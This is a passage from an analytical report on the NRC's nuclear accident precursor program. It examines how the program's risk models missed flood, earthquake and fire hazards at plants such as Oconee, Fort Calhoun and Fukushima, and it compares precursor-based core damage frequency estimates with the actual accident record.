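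The same test has much less effect on the 1970s. If every score from 1969–1979 were divided by ten, 13 events would remain significant, or one for every 33 reactor-years, compared with three in about 3,200 reactor-years since 1993. Dividing by 100 would leave only Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, but two events in 432 reactor-years is still a higher rate than the industry has had since 1990. The improvement between the 1970s and today is therefore very hard to explain by models alone. The evidence for the period since 1990 is more ambiguous.

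Recent changes to the models have raised some scores and lowered others. When scoring degraded conditions, analysts have included earthquakes since 2018 and high winds since 2020, which can only raise the scores. They now also give credit for the portable pumps and generators that plants acquired for long blackouts, which lowered the score at Duane Arnold about tenfold. That reduction reflects a real safety improvement only if the equipment would work as well as the model assumes.

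Rescoring the 31 important precursors from 1990–1993 would help separate the effect of changes in the models from the effect of changes in equipment. Analysts could run each event through a current SPAR model twice, first with the plant's equipment as it was then and then with its present equipment. The difference between the original score and the first result would show the effect of the models, and the difference between the two new results would show the effect of the equipment. The generic models that Ayoub and colleagues published in 2022 apply the same assumptions to events from any decade, so they could serve as a check that takes less work.

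## Floods, earthquakes and fires that the models left out

The NRC's precursor totals measure risk only from events that have happened and from hazards that the plant models include. External hazards, such as earthquakes, floods and high winds, rarely appear in the totals because they are seldom severe and because the models left them out for most of the program's history.

### One cause, many failures

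Precursor analysis counts upsets in the operating record and uses a risk model to estimate the chance that the remaining failures needed for core damage would follow. This works for a loss of grid power, which happens often enough to count and usually does not affect the reliability of the diesel generators.

Suppose the imaginary plant with two diesel trains has a flood wall, and any water that comes over it disables the switchyard and both generators. After such a flood, the chance of core damage is close to 1 instead of 1 in 10,000. The plant's flood risk is then almost equal to the frequency of floods higher than the wall, and the second generator does not reduce it. There are also few near misses, because a flood that stops a foot below the top of the wall breaks no equipment, while one that rises a foot above it may cause an accident.

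Analysts have to estimate the flood's frequency from data outside the plant, usually by extrapolating from smaller floods. Suppose a river rises above 1,000 feet once in 10 years and above 1,003 feet once in 100 years. If every further 3 feet is ten times rarer, the river will pass 1,009 feet once in 10,000 years. If the once-in-a-century level is really 1,004 feet, the same method gives once in about 1,800 years. A one-foot error in the once-in-a-century level therefore changes the estimated risk almost sixfold, and records of pump failures would not reveal the error.

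Pooling data across reactors also helps less than usual. Diesel tests at one plant help estimate how reliable diesels are at another, but a century without a flood on one river is little evidence about a different river. A flood also strikes every reactor on a site together, so three reactor-years at a three-reactor plant amount to one year of exposure to floods.

### What the models covered

Until 2018, according to the NRC, precursor analysts considered an external hazard only if it had tripped the reactor, as when an earthquake cut off the grid, or if the fault was in protection against the hazard, such as a damaged fire barrier. When they scored an ordinary pump failure, they left out the chance that an earthquake would strike while the pump was out of service.

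| Hazard | Coverage in the NRC's plant models |
|---|---|
| Equipment failures and human error inside the plant | All models |
| Earthquakes | All models by December 2017 |
| High winds, including tornadoes and hurricanes | All models since 2020 |
| Internal fires | 23 of 67 models in October 2024 |
| Internal floods, such as burst pipes | Incomplete in July 2024 |
| External floods | On neither of the NRC's 2024 lists |

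The figure for fires comes from Coyne, who also reported that the NRC was extending fire modeling to more plants. When a model lacks a hazard, the analyst makes a rough judgment from the licensee's risk studies or, if there are none, from hazard reviews that the plants completed in the mid-1990s. In September 2025 the NRC published part of a study that covers every internal and external hazard at one two-reactor site. Modeling every hazard is evidently feasible, but the precursor program would need such a model for every plant.

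Leaving out fires can hide most of a fault's risk. In October 2010 a valve failure at Browns Ferry 1, the site of the 1975 cable fire, disabled one loop of a system that removes decay heat. The NRC gave the failure a risk score of 7 × 10⁻⁴, the highest of the seven important precursors in fiscal years 2010 to 2012. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* attributes most of that risk to possible fires. Under the plant's procedures, the crew was to black out the plant deliberately in a serious fire, which multiplied the risk by 10 to 100. A model without fires would have treated the fault as a stuck valve with plenty of backup.

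Weather accounts for a similarly large share of the recent total risk. The NRC counts 74 precursors in 2015–2024, five of them caused by natural phenomena, most often hurricanes and high winds. The Duane Arnold storm caused one of the five. If Hurricane Ida caused the decade's other important precursor, as seems likely, the five make up at least 65 percent of the total risk.

### Water over the dikes at Blayais

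On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dikes of the Blayais plant in southwestern France. The NRC's *Flooding of Nuclear Power Plant Sites Following Upstream Dam Failures*, completed in July 2011, reports that the dikes were too low and had the wrong shape. Water entered underground rooms that held safety equipment, disabled an essential cooling-water pump by submerging the motors, and reached electrical equipment. The flood warning system was inadequate, and plant staff had trouble detecting water in the flooded rooms.

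French authorities rated the Blayais flood at level 2 on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale, which ranks severity but does not estimate probability. The NRC never scored the flood because the precursor program covers only American events. Still, it provided evidence that American experience could not. NRC staff noted that no flood has ever tested the dikes, doors and seals at most plants, so analysts should not assume they always work.

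### Sandbags at Fort Calhoun

The Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska stood beside the Missouri River, only slightly above its normal level.

| Feet above sea level | What the level meant |
|---|---|
| 1,004 | Ground level at the plant |
| 1,006 | Flood that the designers had planned for |
| 1,007 | Limit of permanent protection |
| 1,009.3 | Largest plausible flood without a dam failure, as the Army Corps of Engineers estimated it in 1993 |
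| 1,009.5 | Limit of protection with floodgates installed |
| 1,013–1,014 | Level the owner expected to withstand with sandbags and other temporary barriers |

Robles (2012), in *Closure Memorandum*, reports that on 17 September 2009 NRC inspectors asked the staff to show how they would stack sandbags on the floodgates, the last line of this defense. The staff could not do it because the tops of the gates were too narrow to hold enough bags against four feet of water. The NRC graded the finding Yellow, which made it a precursor.

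Even that grade did not account for the failure of a dam upstream of Fort Calhoun. The plant's mid-1990s hazard review had calculated flood levels that would overtop every barrier, although there would have been some warning. The NRC found that the plant had described a dam failure as "not credible" in its own documents.

The owner bought more portable pumps and made new flood plates that protected the plant up to 1,014 feet, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC In Action*. The river rose the following summer. World Nuclear News' *Flood alert lifted at Fort Calhoun* reports that the reactor had been shut down for refueling since 9 April 2011 and that the emergency notification lasted from 6 June to 29 August. The water peaked at about 1,007 feet, the limit of the permanent protection.

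An electrical breaker at the plant caught fire one day after the emergency began. A badly designed modification to nine breakers caused the fire, and any of the nine might have caught fire in a fairly minor earthquake. The NRC scored this fault at 4 × 10⁻⁴, four times the upper limit for a Yellow finding. The flood does not appear among that year's important precursors.

Fort Calhoun is the strongest argument for the program's way of scoring external hazards, because the NRC found and graded a defect in the plant's flood protection before the river flooded. An inspector's request for a demonstration led to the discovery. No equipment had failed, so an analyst who scored only failures would have had nothing to score before the flood.

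### The dam above Oconee

The three Oconee reactors in South Carolina stand beside Lake Keowee, on ground a few feet below the lake's full level. The Jocassee Dam, about 12 miles upstream, holds back water some 300 feet higher. If it failed suddenly, the flood would overtop the dam at Lake Keowee, swamp the plant and cut off all its normal power. The plant's last resort was the standby shutdown facility, a separate building behind flood walls about five feet high, with equipment to keep the reactors cool.

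Those walls matched a 1983 study by the owner, Duke, which predicted a flood of about 4.7 feet. In 1992 a second Duke study, done for the federal agency that regulates dams, predicted water higher than the walls. According to an NRC draft, the flood would submerge the facility, the cores would overheat, and the containment would fail. The crew would have had three or four hours to prepare, based on the NRC's rule of thumb that a flood wave travels 3 to 4 miles an hour.

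Duke argued that the danger was tolerable because the dam would rarely fail. It estimated a failure frequency of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year and a resulting core damage frequency (CDF) of 7 × 10⁻⁶, which it judged too small to be a vulnerability. That CDF is still two to five times the industry's precursor sum for 2015–2024. An earlier industry risk study had estimated the dam's failure frequency at 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, but the NRC found that the study had wrongly left out several ways a dam can fail.

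An NRC inspection in 2006 disputed Duke's figure, and the staff then made their own estimate. The first version dates from mid-2008 (James, 2010, *Generic Failure Rate Evaluation for the Jocassee Dam*) and was about ten times higher than Duke's figure. If the dam fails about 1.3 times in 10,000 years and core damage is certain to follow, the flood adds 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year to the CDF, nearly 20 times Duke's estimate of that contribution.

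The staff's estimate of the dam failure rate was also uncertain. The NRC's *Oconee Flood Issue*, a set of staff slides, derives the rate from two failures, in Montana in 1952 and Colorado in 1965. With only two failures to count, the true rate could be three times higher or five times lower because of chance alone. Both dams were also less than 80 feet high, so they may be a poor guide to a dam the size of Jocassee. Still, the dispute over the dam's failure rate was the one that mattered, and precursor analysis had no data to contribute to it.

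Duke's low figure also went into Oconee's hazard review and license renewal application, and the NRC suspected that other plants had used it to dismiss their own flood risk. ENR's *Duke Devising Contingency Shutdown Plan for Oconee Unit* reports that in 2008 the NRC's research staff said they had not known about Duke's 1992 study or the agency's own 1994 inspection report.

An opening in Oconee's flood wall drew the regulator's attention. Workers had run temporary cables through it, and inspectors made a finding. ΔCDP can measure a fault like this because it measures departures from a plant's normal condition. But if a flood would go over the wall anyway, the opening adds no risk and its ΔCDP is zero. The score therefore falls as the true flood hazard gets worse. At Oconee the danger was part of the plant's normal condition, so ΔCDP did not capture it.

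The dam had not failed, so there was no initiating event to score either. Yet NRC staff wrote in a comment on a draft letter to Duke, "No other potential initiating event at Oconee is as risk significant."

In July 2010 James asked the NRC to consider whether dam failures threatened plants other than Oconee. Her memo rated six plants, including Oconee and Fort Calhoun, as highly vulnerable to flooding from dams and nine reactors in other states as moderately vulnerable, according to PEER, an advocacy group that published it. She wrote that most safety reviews had excluded dam failure, so "its risk contribution has not been addressed to date". The NRC accepted the question for screening on 9 August 2010, seven months before the Fukushima accident.

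### Stronger earthquakes in the east

In 2005 the NRC also opened a generic issue (a safety question that affects several plants) on earthquakes, because newer research had raised the estimated frequency of strong shaking in the central and eastern United States. An assessment in August 2010 put the seismic CDF at each plant there at or below about 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and concluded that some plants needed further study.

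The issue had no precursor score because no event had occurred. But a seismic core-damage frequency of even 10⁻⁵ at one plant would be three to seven times the industry's average precursor sum for 2015–2024.

On 23 August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia cut off grid power to both reactors at North Anna. Unit 1's steam-driven feedwater pump was out of service for testing, and one of Unit 2's diesel generators failed. The NRC estimated Unit 1's conditional core damage probability (CCDP) at 3 × 10⁻⁴, mostly from the chance of a complete blackout.

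Analysts calculate a CCDP for the event as it happened, including the strength of the earthquake, so it leaves out the chance of stronger shaking. At Davis-Besse, however, they allowed for the chance that the cavity could have grown larger than the one workers found. Doing the same for North Anna would have meant estimating a distribution of earthquake strengths and the damage each would cause, which the ordinary method does not require.

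### What was known at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down, and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the seawater pumps, most of the generators and much of the electrical switchgear. The three cores melted over the following days.

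The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 meters above sea level. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had seen several estimates of how high a tsunami could reach.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest water on record nearby, from the 1960 Chilean earthquake | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Japanese engineering society's method, using known earthquakes | 5.7 m |
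| 2008 | An earthquake like that of 1896 farther north, moved to the sea off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2008–2009 | Reconstruction of a tsunami in the year 869 | About 9 m |
| 2011 | Actual flood around Units 1 to 4 | About 11 to 15 m |

The 2008 calculation followed a government assessment from 2002, which held that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench. The assessment put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20 percent for the whole trench and about 6 percent for any particular stretch. TEPCO asked the engineering society to study the question further and did not raise its defenses in the meantime. It reported the 15.7-meter figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

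TEPCO had some reason for doubt, because there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima and specialists disagreed about the 2002 assessment. The 2011 earthquake was also much larger than the one in the 2008 calculation, so the calculated tsunami height was close to the actual one partly by luck. But a 6 percent chance in 30 years is 2 × 10⁻³ per year. If only half of such earthquakes would have flooded the site, and every flood led to core damage, the CDF from tsunamis alone was about 10⁻³ per reactor-year, ten times the limit that international guidelines set for older plants.

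### What a precursor program would have shown in 2010

If Japanese analysts had run a program like the NRC's at Fukushima Daiichi, they would have had some relevant events to study. In October 1991, seawater from a corroded pipe flooded part of the Unit 1 turbine building and disabled a diesel generator. In June 2010, Unit 2 lost its normal power supply and its water level fell before the crew restored cooling.

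Precursor analysis would have scored the 2010 event using the ordinary chance that the diesel generators would fail, and the 1991 leak as one broken generator with others available. A careful analyst might have asked what else the leaking water could reach. The leak was probably the best lead in the plant's own record because it drew attention to the generators in basements, but it gave no information about how often the sea would flood the plant.

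An analyst could have used the 2008 calculation to score the site's low elevation as a degraded condition. At about 10⁻³ a year, it would have been a significant precursor every year. But the plant complied with its license and no equipment was broken, so no event report would have prompted the analysis. A precursor program could only have reproduced a number that TEPCO already had from seismology and a wave calculation.

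Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometers south of the plant, had a near miss, but it came in the same disaster, too late to serve as a warning. Daini suffered the same earthquake and major flooding. Wheatley and colleagues call it a true near miss because one of its four outside power lines survived and the crew managed the accident outstandingly well. Three of its four reactors had lost their normal way of passing heat to the sea, and workers laid some nine kilometers of cable by hand to get pumps running again.

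Fukushima Daini would score very high. If its surviving offsite power line had a one in five chance of failing, and a blackout would have damaged a core half the time, the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) would be 0.1, or 100,000 times the 10⁻⁶ precursor threshold. Equipment near misses usually come months or years before an accident, but a rare regional hazard can cause both at once, as when Daini's near miss came within the same hour as the accident at Daiichi.

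An earlier earthquake, in 2007, shook TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant harder than its designers had allowed for. This suggested that Japanese hazard estimates could be too low, though the earthquake struck a different coast and caused no dangerous tsunami.

### The new hazard estimates after 2011

In March 2012 the NRC asked the owners of every operating American plant for new earthquake estimates and for flood hazards recalculated with present-day methods, including floods from dam failures. The staff already knew that some margins were thin. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the largest plausible flood with waves would reach 706.7 feet, but the plant was protected only to about 705 feet. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, it would reach 741.2 feet, more than 13 feet above the plant's ground level. If that happened, the owner planned to shut the plant down and let several buildings flood, while keeping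 essential equipment dry or able to run under water.

At most sites, the new calculations produced at least one kind of flood worse than the designers had assumed, often from extreme local rainfall. Several owners had to improve their defenses or show that they could cope. Oconee's case began before Fukushima and took the longest. Duke committed to flood protection there in 2010 after two years of analysis, according to WGOG's *Flood protection improvements at Oconee Nuclear*. In 2016, 24 years after the study that first showed water over the wall, Duke finished new flood walls and moved power lines and equipment to drier places. The NRC judged the changes adequate that June, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Agrees Modifications to South Carolina Nuclear Plant Adequate If Dam Fails* (2016).

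Inspectors also kept finding defects in existing barriers. Arkansas Nuclear One is another of the six plants on James's list. Its owner had failed to design, build and maintain barriers that could keep floodwater away from safety equipment at both reactors, according to the NRC's *Final Significance Determination of Yellow Finding and Notice of Violation*, issued in 2014, more than three years after Fukushima.

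In January 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a rule that requires plants to protect their portable emergency equipment against the hazards in their original design, and left the newer hazard estimates to case-by-case decisions. The agency now has a standing process for reviewing new research on natural hazards. A 2025 NRC report describes a database of each plant's design flood levels, earthquakes and wind loads, which the staff update as they get new information. At Oconee, evidence of a larger flood went unread for years, and this process addresses that problem more directly than any precursor score could.

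### Was this ever the program's job?

The precursor program's stated task is to review operating experience and identify precursors in it, so its defenders can fairly say that its analysts should not be blamed for missing the risk from a dam that had not failed. The NRC has inspections, hazard reviews and the generic issues program to find hazards that plants have not experienced, and both the dam and the earthquake questions had come up there before 2011.

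The defense is weaker for the program's totals, because the NRC also described the program as a way to track core damage risk over time and as a partial check on risk assessments. An index that omits a hazard cannot be used to tell whether the risk from that hazard is rising or falling, or to check risk assessments where they are least certain. Wheatley and colleagues similarly say that their own precursor-based estimates may not fully capture rare accidents beyond a plant's design.

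The program could cover part of the gap by scoring a plant's protection against the best current estimate of a hazard instead of the estimate in its license. Under that rule, if the NRC's dam-failure rate was right, Oconee's flood wall would have been an important precursor in every year from 1992 until the new walls were finished. With Duke's rate, it would have scored about 10⁻⁵ and attracted much less attention.

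## Precursor estimates compared with actual core-damage accidents

An estimated core damage frequency (CDF) implies a certain number of accidents, which can be compared with the number that occurred. No American power reactor has damaged its core since Three Mile Island. Judging by the size of the fleet, American reactors ran for about 4,500 reactor-years from 1980 to the end of 2024. The NRC's count gives a similar figure. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) puts the experience of American plants at about 3,840 reactor-years, including the years before the accident. Subtracting the 432 reactor-years of 1969–1979 and adding operation since that count gives about 4,300 by the end of 2024, a difference too small to affect the results.

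### The 1982 rate after Three Mile Island

Oak Ridge's 1982 estimate was 1.7 to 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. If that rate had continued, American reactors would have had between 8 and 20 such accidents since 1980. The chance of having none, e^(−λT) for a rate λ over T reactor-years, would have been about 1 in 2,100 at the low end of the range and about 2 in a billion at the high end. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the high end could be rejected by the late 1980s and the low end by the late 1990s.

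The rate therefore did not persist, but that does not show it was wrong for the 1970s. Minarick and Kukielka offered it only as a description of the past and expected it to fall considerably. They named two changes at pressurized water reactors. Crews could now cool the core with the high-pressure emergency pumps if auxiliary feedwater failed, and at least one auxiliary feedwater pump would work without alternating current.

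In August 1982 Purple (1982), an NRC official, sent the Oak Ridge results to the boards handling licenses for about a dozen plants in *Board Notification*. He told them that the report was a contractor's assessment of past probabilities, not an NRC position, and that changes the agency had already required should mitigate about 85 percent of the risk. The figure probably came directly from the list of scores, because Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco supplied 1.64 of the total of 1.94, or 85 percent. If so, he assumed that the changes would eliminate the risk from those three kinds of event.

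That assumption looks generous, and an agency that was licensing new plants had an interest in making it, but it gives a testable forecast. The remaining 15 percent is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one to three accidents in 4,500 reactor-years. The chance of no accidents would be 32 percent at the low end and 5 percent at the high end. Purple expected other improvements to reduce the risk further, and nothing in the record suggests he was too optimistic.

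### Later precursor sums

Cottrell and colleagues estimated a core-damage frequency of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for 1980–1981, against a revised 2.3 × 10⁻³ for 1969–1979. Precursors were about as common per reactor-year in both periods, so the drop came from lower precursor scores. They warned that the new figure was very uncertain and indicated only a downward trend. In the foreword to their report, the NRC called the two years transitional because plants were still making the changes required after Three Mile Island.

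The revised estimate for 1969–1979 equals the observed rate of one accident in 432 reactor-years, or 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, but the sum used to calculate it includes that accident, so the match does not test the estimate. The later estimates can be compared with the accident record that followed. The table assumes that each rate held for all 4,500 reactor-years.

| Estimate | Rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected | Chance of none |
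|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 sum, high end | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1969–1979 sum, low end | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 7.7 | 0.05% |
| 1980–1981 sum | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 | 49% |
| 1990–1993 sum | about 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 | 87% |
| 2015–2024 sum | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 99% |
| WASH-1400 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 80% |

Every estimate for a period after 1979 is consistent with the accident record, and so is the WASH-1400 estimate, which had looked too low when the 1982 report came out. This is weak support for any of them, because a rate of one accident in a million reactor-years would also be consistent with the record.

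The newest precursor sums are also much lower than the plant owners' risk assessments. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors that covered fires, floods and earthquakes as well as equipment failures. The estimates ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. That average is 17 to 33 times the precursor sum for 2015–2024. In 1982, by contrast, the precursor sum was at least 34 times the leading risk assessment's estimate. Much of the recent gap probably arises because precursor sums include little of the risk from fires and external hazards. The accident record is not enough to tell which figure is more accurate, because the chance of no accidents would be 99 percent at the precursor rate and 80 percent at the owners' average.

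### What a record without accidents can show

The highest accident rate λ still compatible with a record of no accidents can be taken as the rate that would give only a 5 percent chance of such a record. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λ = 3.0/T, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for 4,500 reactor-years.

International guidelines set a limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for older plants and 10⁻⁵ for new ones. The chance of an accident-free record is 64 percent at the first rate and 96 percent at the second, so the record is only 1.5 times as likely at the lower rate. Rejecting 10⁻⁴ at the same 5 percent standard would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or more than three centuries with 95 reactors. Rejecting 10⁻⁵ would take over three thousand years.

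Starting the count just after an accident also makes the industry look safer than it is. The justification is that plants changed after the accident, but they changed gradually. Siu and colleagues kept Three Mile Island in the record and estimated a core-damage frequency of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁵ and a 95th percentile of 8 × 10⁻⁴. They pointed out that with so few events, very small frequencies remain possible.

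They also estimated the frequency of large early releases, in which radioactivity escapes the containment before emergency measures can protect people nearby. No American power reactor has had one. From zero events in 3,840 reactor-years, they derived a mean of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, with a 5th percentile of 2 × 10⁻⁹ and a 95th percentile of 10⁻⁴. The simple formula would give an upper bound of 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the same record. Their bound is eight times lower because of the prior, the distribution they assumed before looking at the data, and they say such results depend heavily on it.

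### Which accidents count worldwide

Reactors outside the United States have more total operating time than American ones and have had more accidents. After the Fukushima accident, several researchers estimated accident rates by dividing the number of accidents worldwide by 14,400 to 15,400 reactor-years of operation. Siu and colleagues compared these estimates, and Wheatley and colleagues added their own two years later.

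| Accidents counted | Number | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Any reactor that ever supplied a grid, including small and experimental ones | 11 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima Daiichi, and Fermi 1 in Michigan | 6 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same without Fermi 1 | 5 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi | 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima Daiichi as one | 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

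The longest list includes the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California, Chapelcross 2 in Scotland, two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France and Greifswald 5 in East Germany. Wheatley and colleagues count only commercial power stations and cite a common threshold of 1 percent of the core melted.

These choices matter less than the statistical uncertainty. The estimate changes by a factor of four between the longest list and the shortest, while the published 95 percent interval for the shortest list alone runs from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 14.

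One tsunami damaged three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, so the three accidents are not independent. Counting all three is right for the average number of damaged cores per reactor-year, but it makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The problem is severe when the estimate covers a small group of reactors. One published estimate, for boiling water reactors with the two older types of containment, was 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, based on three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, all at Fukushima Daiichi.

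Even if Fukushima is counted once, the worldwide record shows that the average core-damage frequency was almost certainly above 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which the American record cannot show. At 10⁻⁵, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be 0.15, and the chance of three or more separate accidents would be about 1 in 2,000. At 10⁻⁴, that chance would be about 19 percent, so the world's reactors may have met the limit for older plants.

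### Whether the world's reactors belong in one group

Siu and colleagues argue that the NRC should not base its decisions on worldwide accident statistics, because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all plants as identical in design and operating conditions. Risk estimates for American boiling water reactors alone range from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵, and plants abroad differ more. Plants also improve after accidents, which a historical average ignores. NRC staff gave the same answer in 2015 when a member of the public wanted them to use accident statistics in the license renewal for Davis-Besse.

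This work began as a reply to critics who complained after the Fukushima accident that risk assessments had not predicted it and gave much lower frequencies than the accident record. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, asked for a response in 2013. The reply concedes that worldwide figures have some value, because a large gap between them and the risk assessments, together with knowledge of what caused the accidents, should prompt analysts to reexamine their models.

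Wheatley and colleagues defend pooling because most of the world's reactors belong to one generation, come in a few design classes from a few vendors, and face similar threats, such as pipe breaks and lost grid power. They also argue that similar events preceded every major accident, which they take as a sign that plants have a lot in common. They need only a rough figure for the whole industry.

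The two sides are partly answering different questions. Even if reactors differ, dividing accidents by reactor-years still gives a fair estimate of their average accident frequency over the period. Exchangeability is needed only to apply that average to one plant or to next year. The NRC is therefore right that a worldwide figure cannot decide whether Davis-Besse should change a pump. But this objection does not exempt estimates for a whole fleet from comparison with the accident record. Siu and colleagues make such an estimate by multiplying the average core-damage frequency from American risk assessments by the number of reactors. Assuming that the fleet stays as it is, they get a chance of about 0.5 percent a year of a core-damage accident somewhere in the country. The same calculation with risk assessments from the mid-1990s gave 1 percent.

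The strongest reason to exclude Chernobyl from a comparison with Western plants is that Western countries did not use its reactor design for power stations. Fukushima Daiichi is harder to exclude because its reactors were of American design and many similar ones operate in the United States, though the plant differed from those in its site.

### Near misses and accidents by region

Wheatley and colleagues also calculated precursor sums for four regions and reported the contribution of the major accidents separately. Subtracting that contribution makes the test fairer, because the sum then excludes the accidents it is supposed to predict. Multiplying the remaining sum by each region's reactor-years gives the number of damaged cores expected from the near misses alone.

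| Region | Reactor-years | Sum without major accidents | Accidents implied | Cores damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 | 1 |
| Northern and western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, Korea and India | 2,800 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 | 1 |
| All four | 14,900 | | 3.2 | 5 |

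The risk estimated from near misses adds up to about three accidents, close to the three that occurred, which damaged five cores. The match is good everywhere except in Japan, where the accident was caused by an external hazard that near misses at the plants could hardly have revealed. The sum for that region also leaves out the events at Fukushima Daini, which happened in the same disaster.

The agreement is encouraging but fragile. Scores outside the United States are translated from International Nuclear Event Scale ratings using a guideline from the Swiss regulator, rather than calculated, and the researchers call them very imprecise. The count of actual accidents is also open to dispute, since the longest worldwide list includes two in France and one in Scotland. The generic plant models of Ayoub and colleagues could replace the translated ratings with calculated scores, but they leave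 out external hazards and so would not improve the result for Japan.

If the regional sums overcount fourfold, as the sum for the imaginary plant did, the corrected total would be 0.8 accidents, with about a 5 percent chance of three or more separate accidents. Omissions have therefore probably offset much of the overcounting, worldwide and over the whole period.

For the United States after 1980, the same researchers estimated a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents per reactor-year. This implies 0.2 accidents over the 3,440 reactor-years covered, which is consistent with none having occurred. They found similar rates of about 10⁻⁴ in western Europe.

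### The warning at Davis-Besse in 1977

Precursor analysis could find the weaknesses that lead to accidents even when its frequency estimate was wrong. The best-known case is Davis-Besse, a new plant of the same make as Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977 it was running at about 9 percent power when it had a feedwater upset. A relief valve on the reactor circuit opened and stuck. Pressure fell while the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators, trusting the level, shut off the high-pressure emergency pumps. About 20 minutes later they closed a second valve in the same line, and the core was not damaged.

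Eighteen months later, the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with a reactor that had been near full power. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that an engineer at the manufacturer had warned in an internal memorandum, more than a year before the accident, that such an event at full power could well uncover the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had told plant operators what to do differently.

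The Oak Ridge analysts scored the 1977 event low because the plant's report contained too little information about the pumps. A complete report might not have raised the score by much, because analysts score an event as it happened, and a new reactor at 9 percent power has little decay heat. The score would have been accurate for Davis-Besse that day but misleading for every similar plant at full power. The important fact was that trained operators had misread the pressurizer, which was clear from the sequence of events without a probability estimate. Mistakes of this kind were common. Minarick and Kukielka found human error in about 38 percent of their 52 significant precursors.

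The case is still weak evidence that precursors predict accidents, because people recognized it as the forerunner of Three Mile Island only afterwards. With 169 precursors recorded for 1969–1979, a searcher could probably find one that resembled almost any accident. Wheatley and colleagues' claim that every major accident had forerunners has the same problem unless one also counts the forerunners that no major accident followed.

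A better test uses rankings published before an accident. In their 1984 report, Cottrell and colleagues ranked safety functions by how much each one protected against core damage. Long-term core cooling ranked first at boiling water reactors, and they judged that improving it would also reduce risk the most. At pressurized water reactors, they judged the most useful improvement to be "feed and bleed", in which emergency pumps push water into the reactor while a relief valve releases heat as steam.

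The next light-water reactors to melt were boiling water reactors at Fukushima Daiichi that lost their cooling. Siu and colleagues cite estimates that damage began about 4 hours after the earthquake in Unit 1, 42 hours after it in Unit 3 and 77 hours after it in Unit 2. In Units 2 and 3, early cooling worked but long-term cooling failed. Precursor analysis had identified long-term cooling as the important function 27 years earlier, but nothing in the precursors pointed to a tsunami as the cause. The ranking covered American plants and did not single out any site, so this is only one partial success.

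The 1980–1981 events also showed gaps in the models. About 47 percent of the estimate for pressurized water reactors came from sequences that did not fit the program's standard event trees. That result is more useful than the total for deciding where to look for weaknesses.

### Whether core damage frequency is a useful measure

All these comparisons assume that a CDF exists. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) dispute this in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* They define CDF as the number of core-damage events a reactor has had by time t, divided by t, as t grows without limit. The CDF exists only if this ratio converges to a constant, and they think it usually will not, because climate change alters the weather, earthquakes come in clusters, and engineers keep finding and fixing faults. They add that a real reactor will suffer core damage at most once, so even the word "frequency"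 is awkward.

Their other argument applies even if the constant exists. Standard risk assessments multiply the rate of upsets by the share of the time that the safety equipment is unavailable. This is correct only if upsets are no more likely when the equipment is down than at other times. Otherwise the formula needs another term:

CDF = average upset rate × average unavailability + covariance of the two

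The covariance is positive when high upset rates and broken equipment tend to coincide. Suppose that at the imaginary plant storms blow for 1 percent of the time. Half of all grid losses happen in storms, and so does half of the time that both diesel trains are down. The yearly averages are unchanged, at 0.1 grid losses and 1 chance in 10,000 that both trains are out, so the standard formula still gives 10⁻⁵. During a storm, however, the grid fails at a rate of 5 times a year and both trains are out 0.5 percent of the time. Storms alone then contribute

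0.01 × 5 × 0.005 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year

which is 25 times the standard answer.

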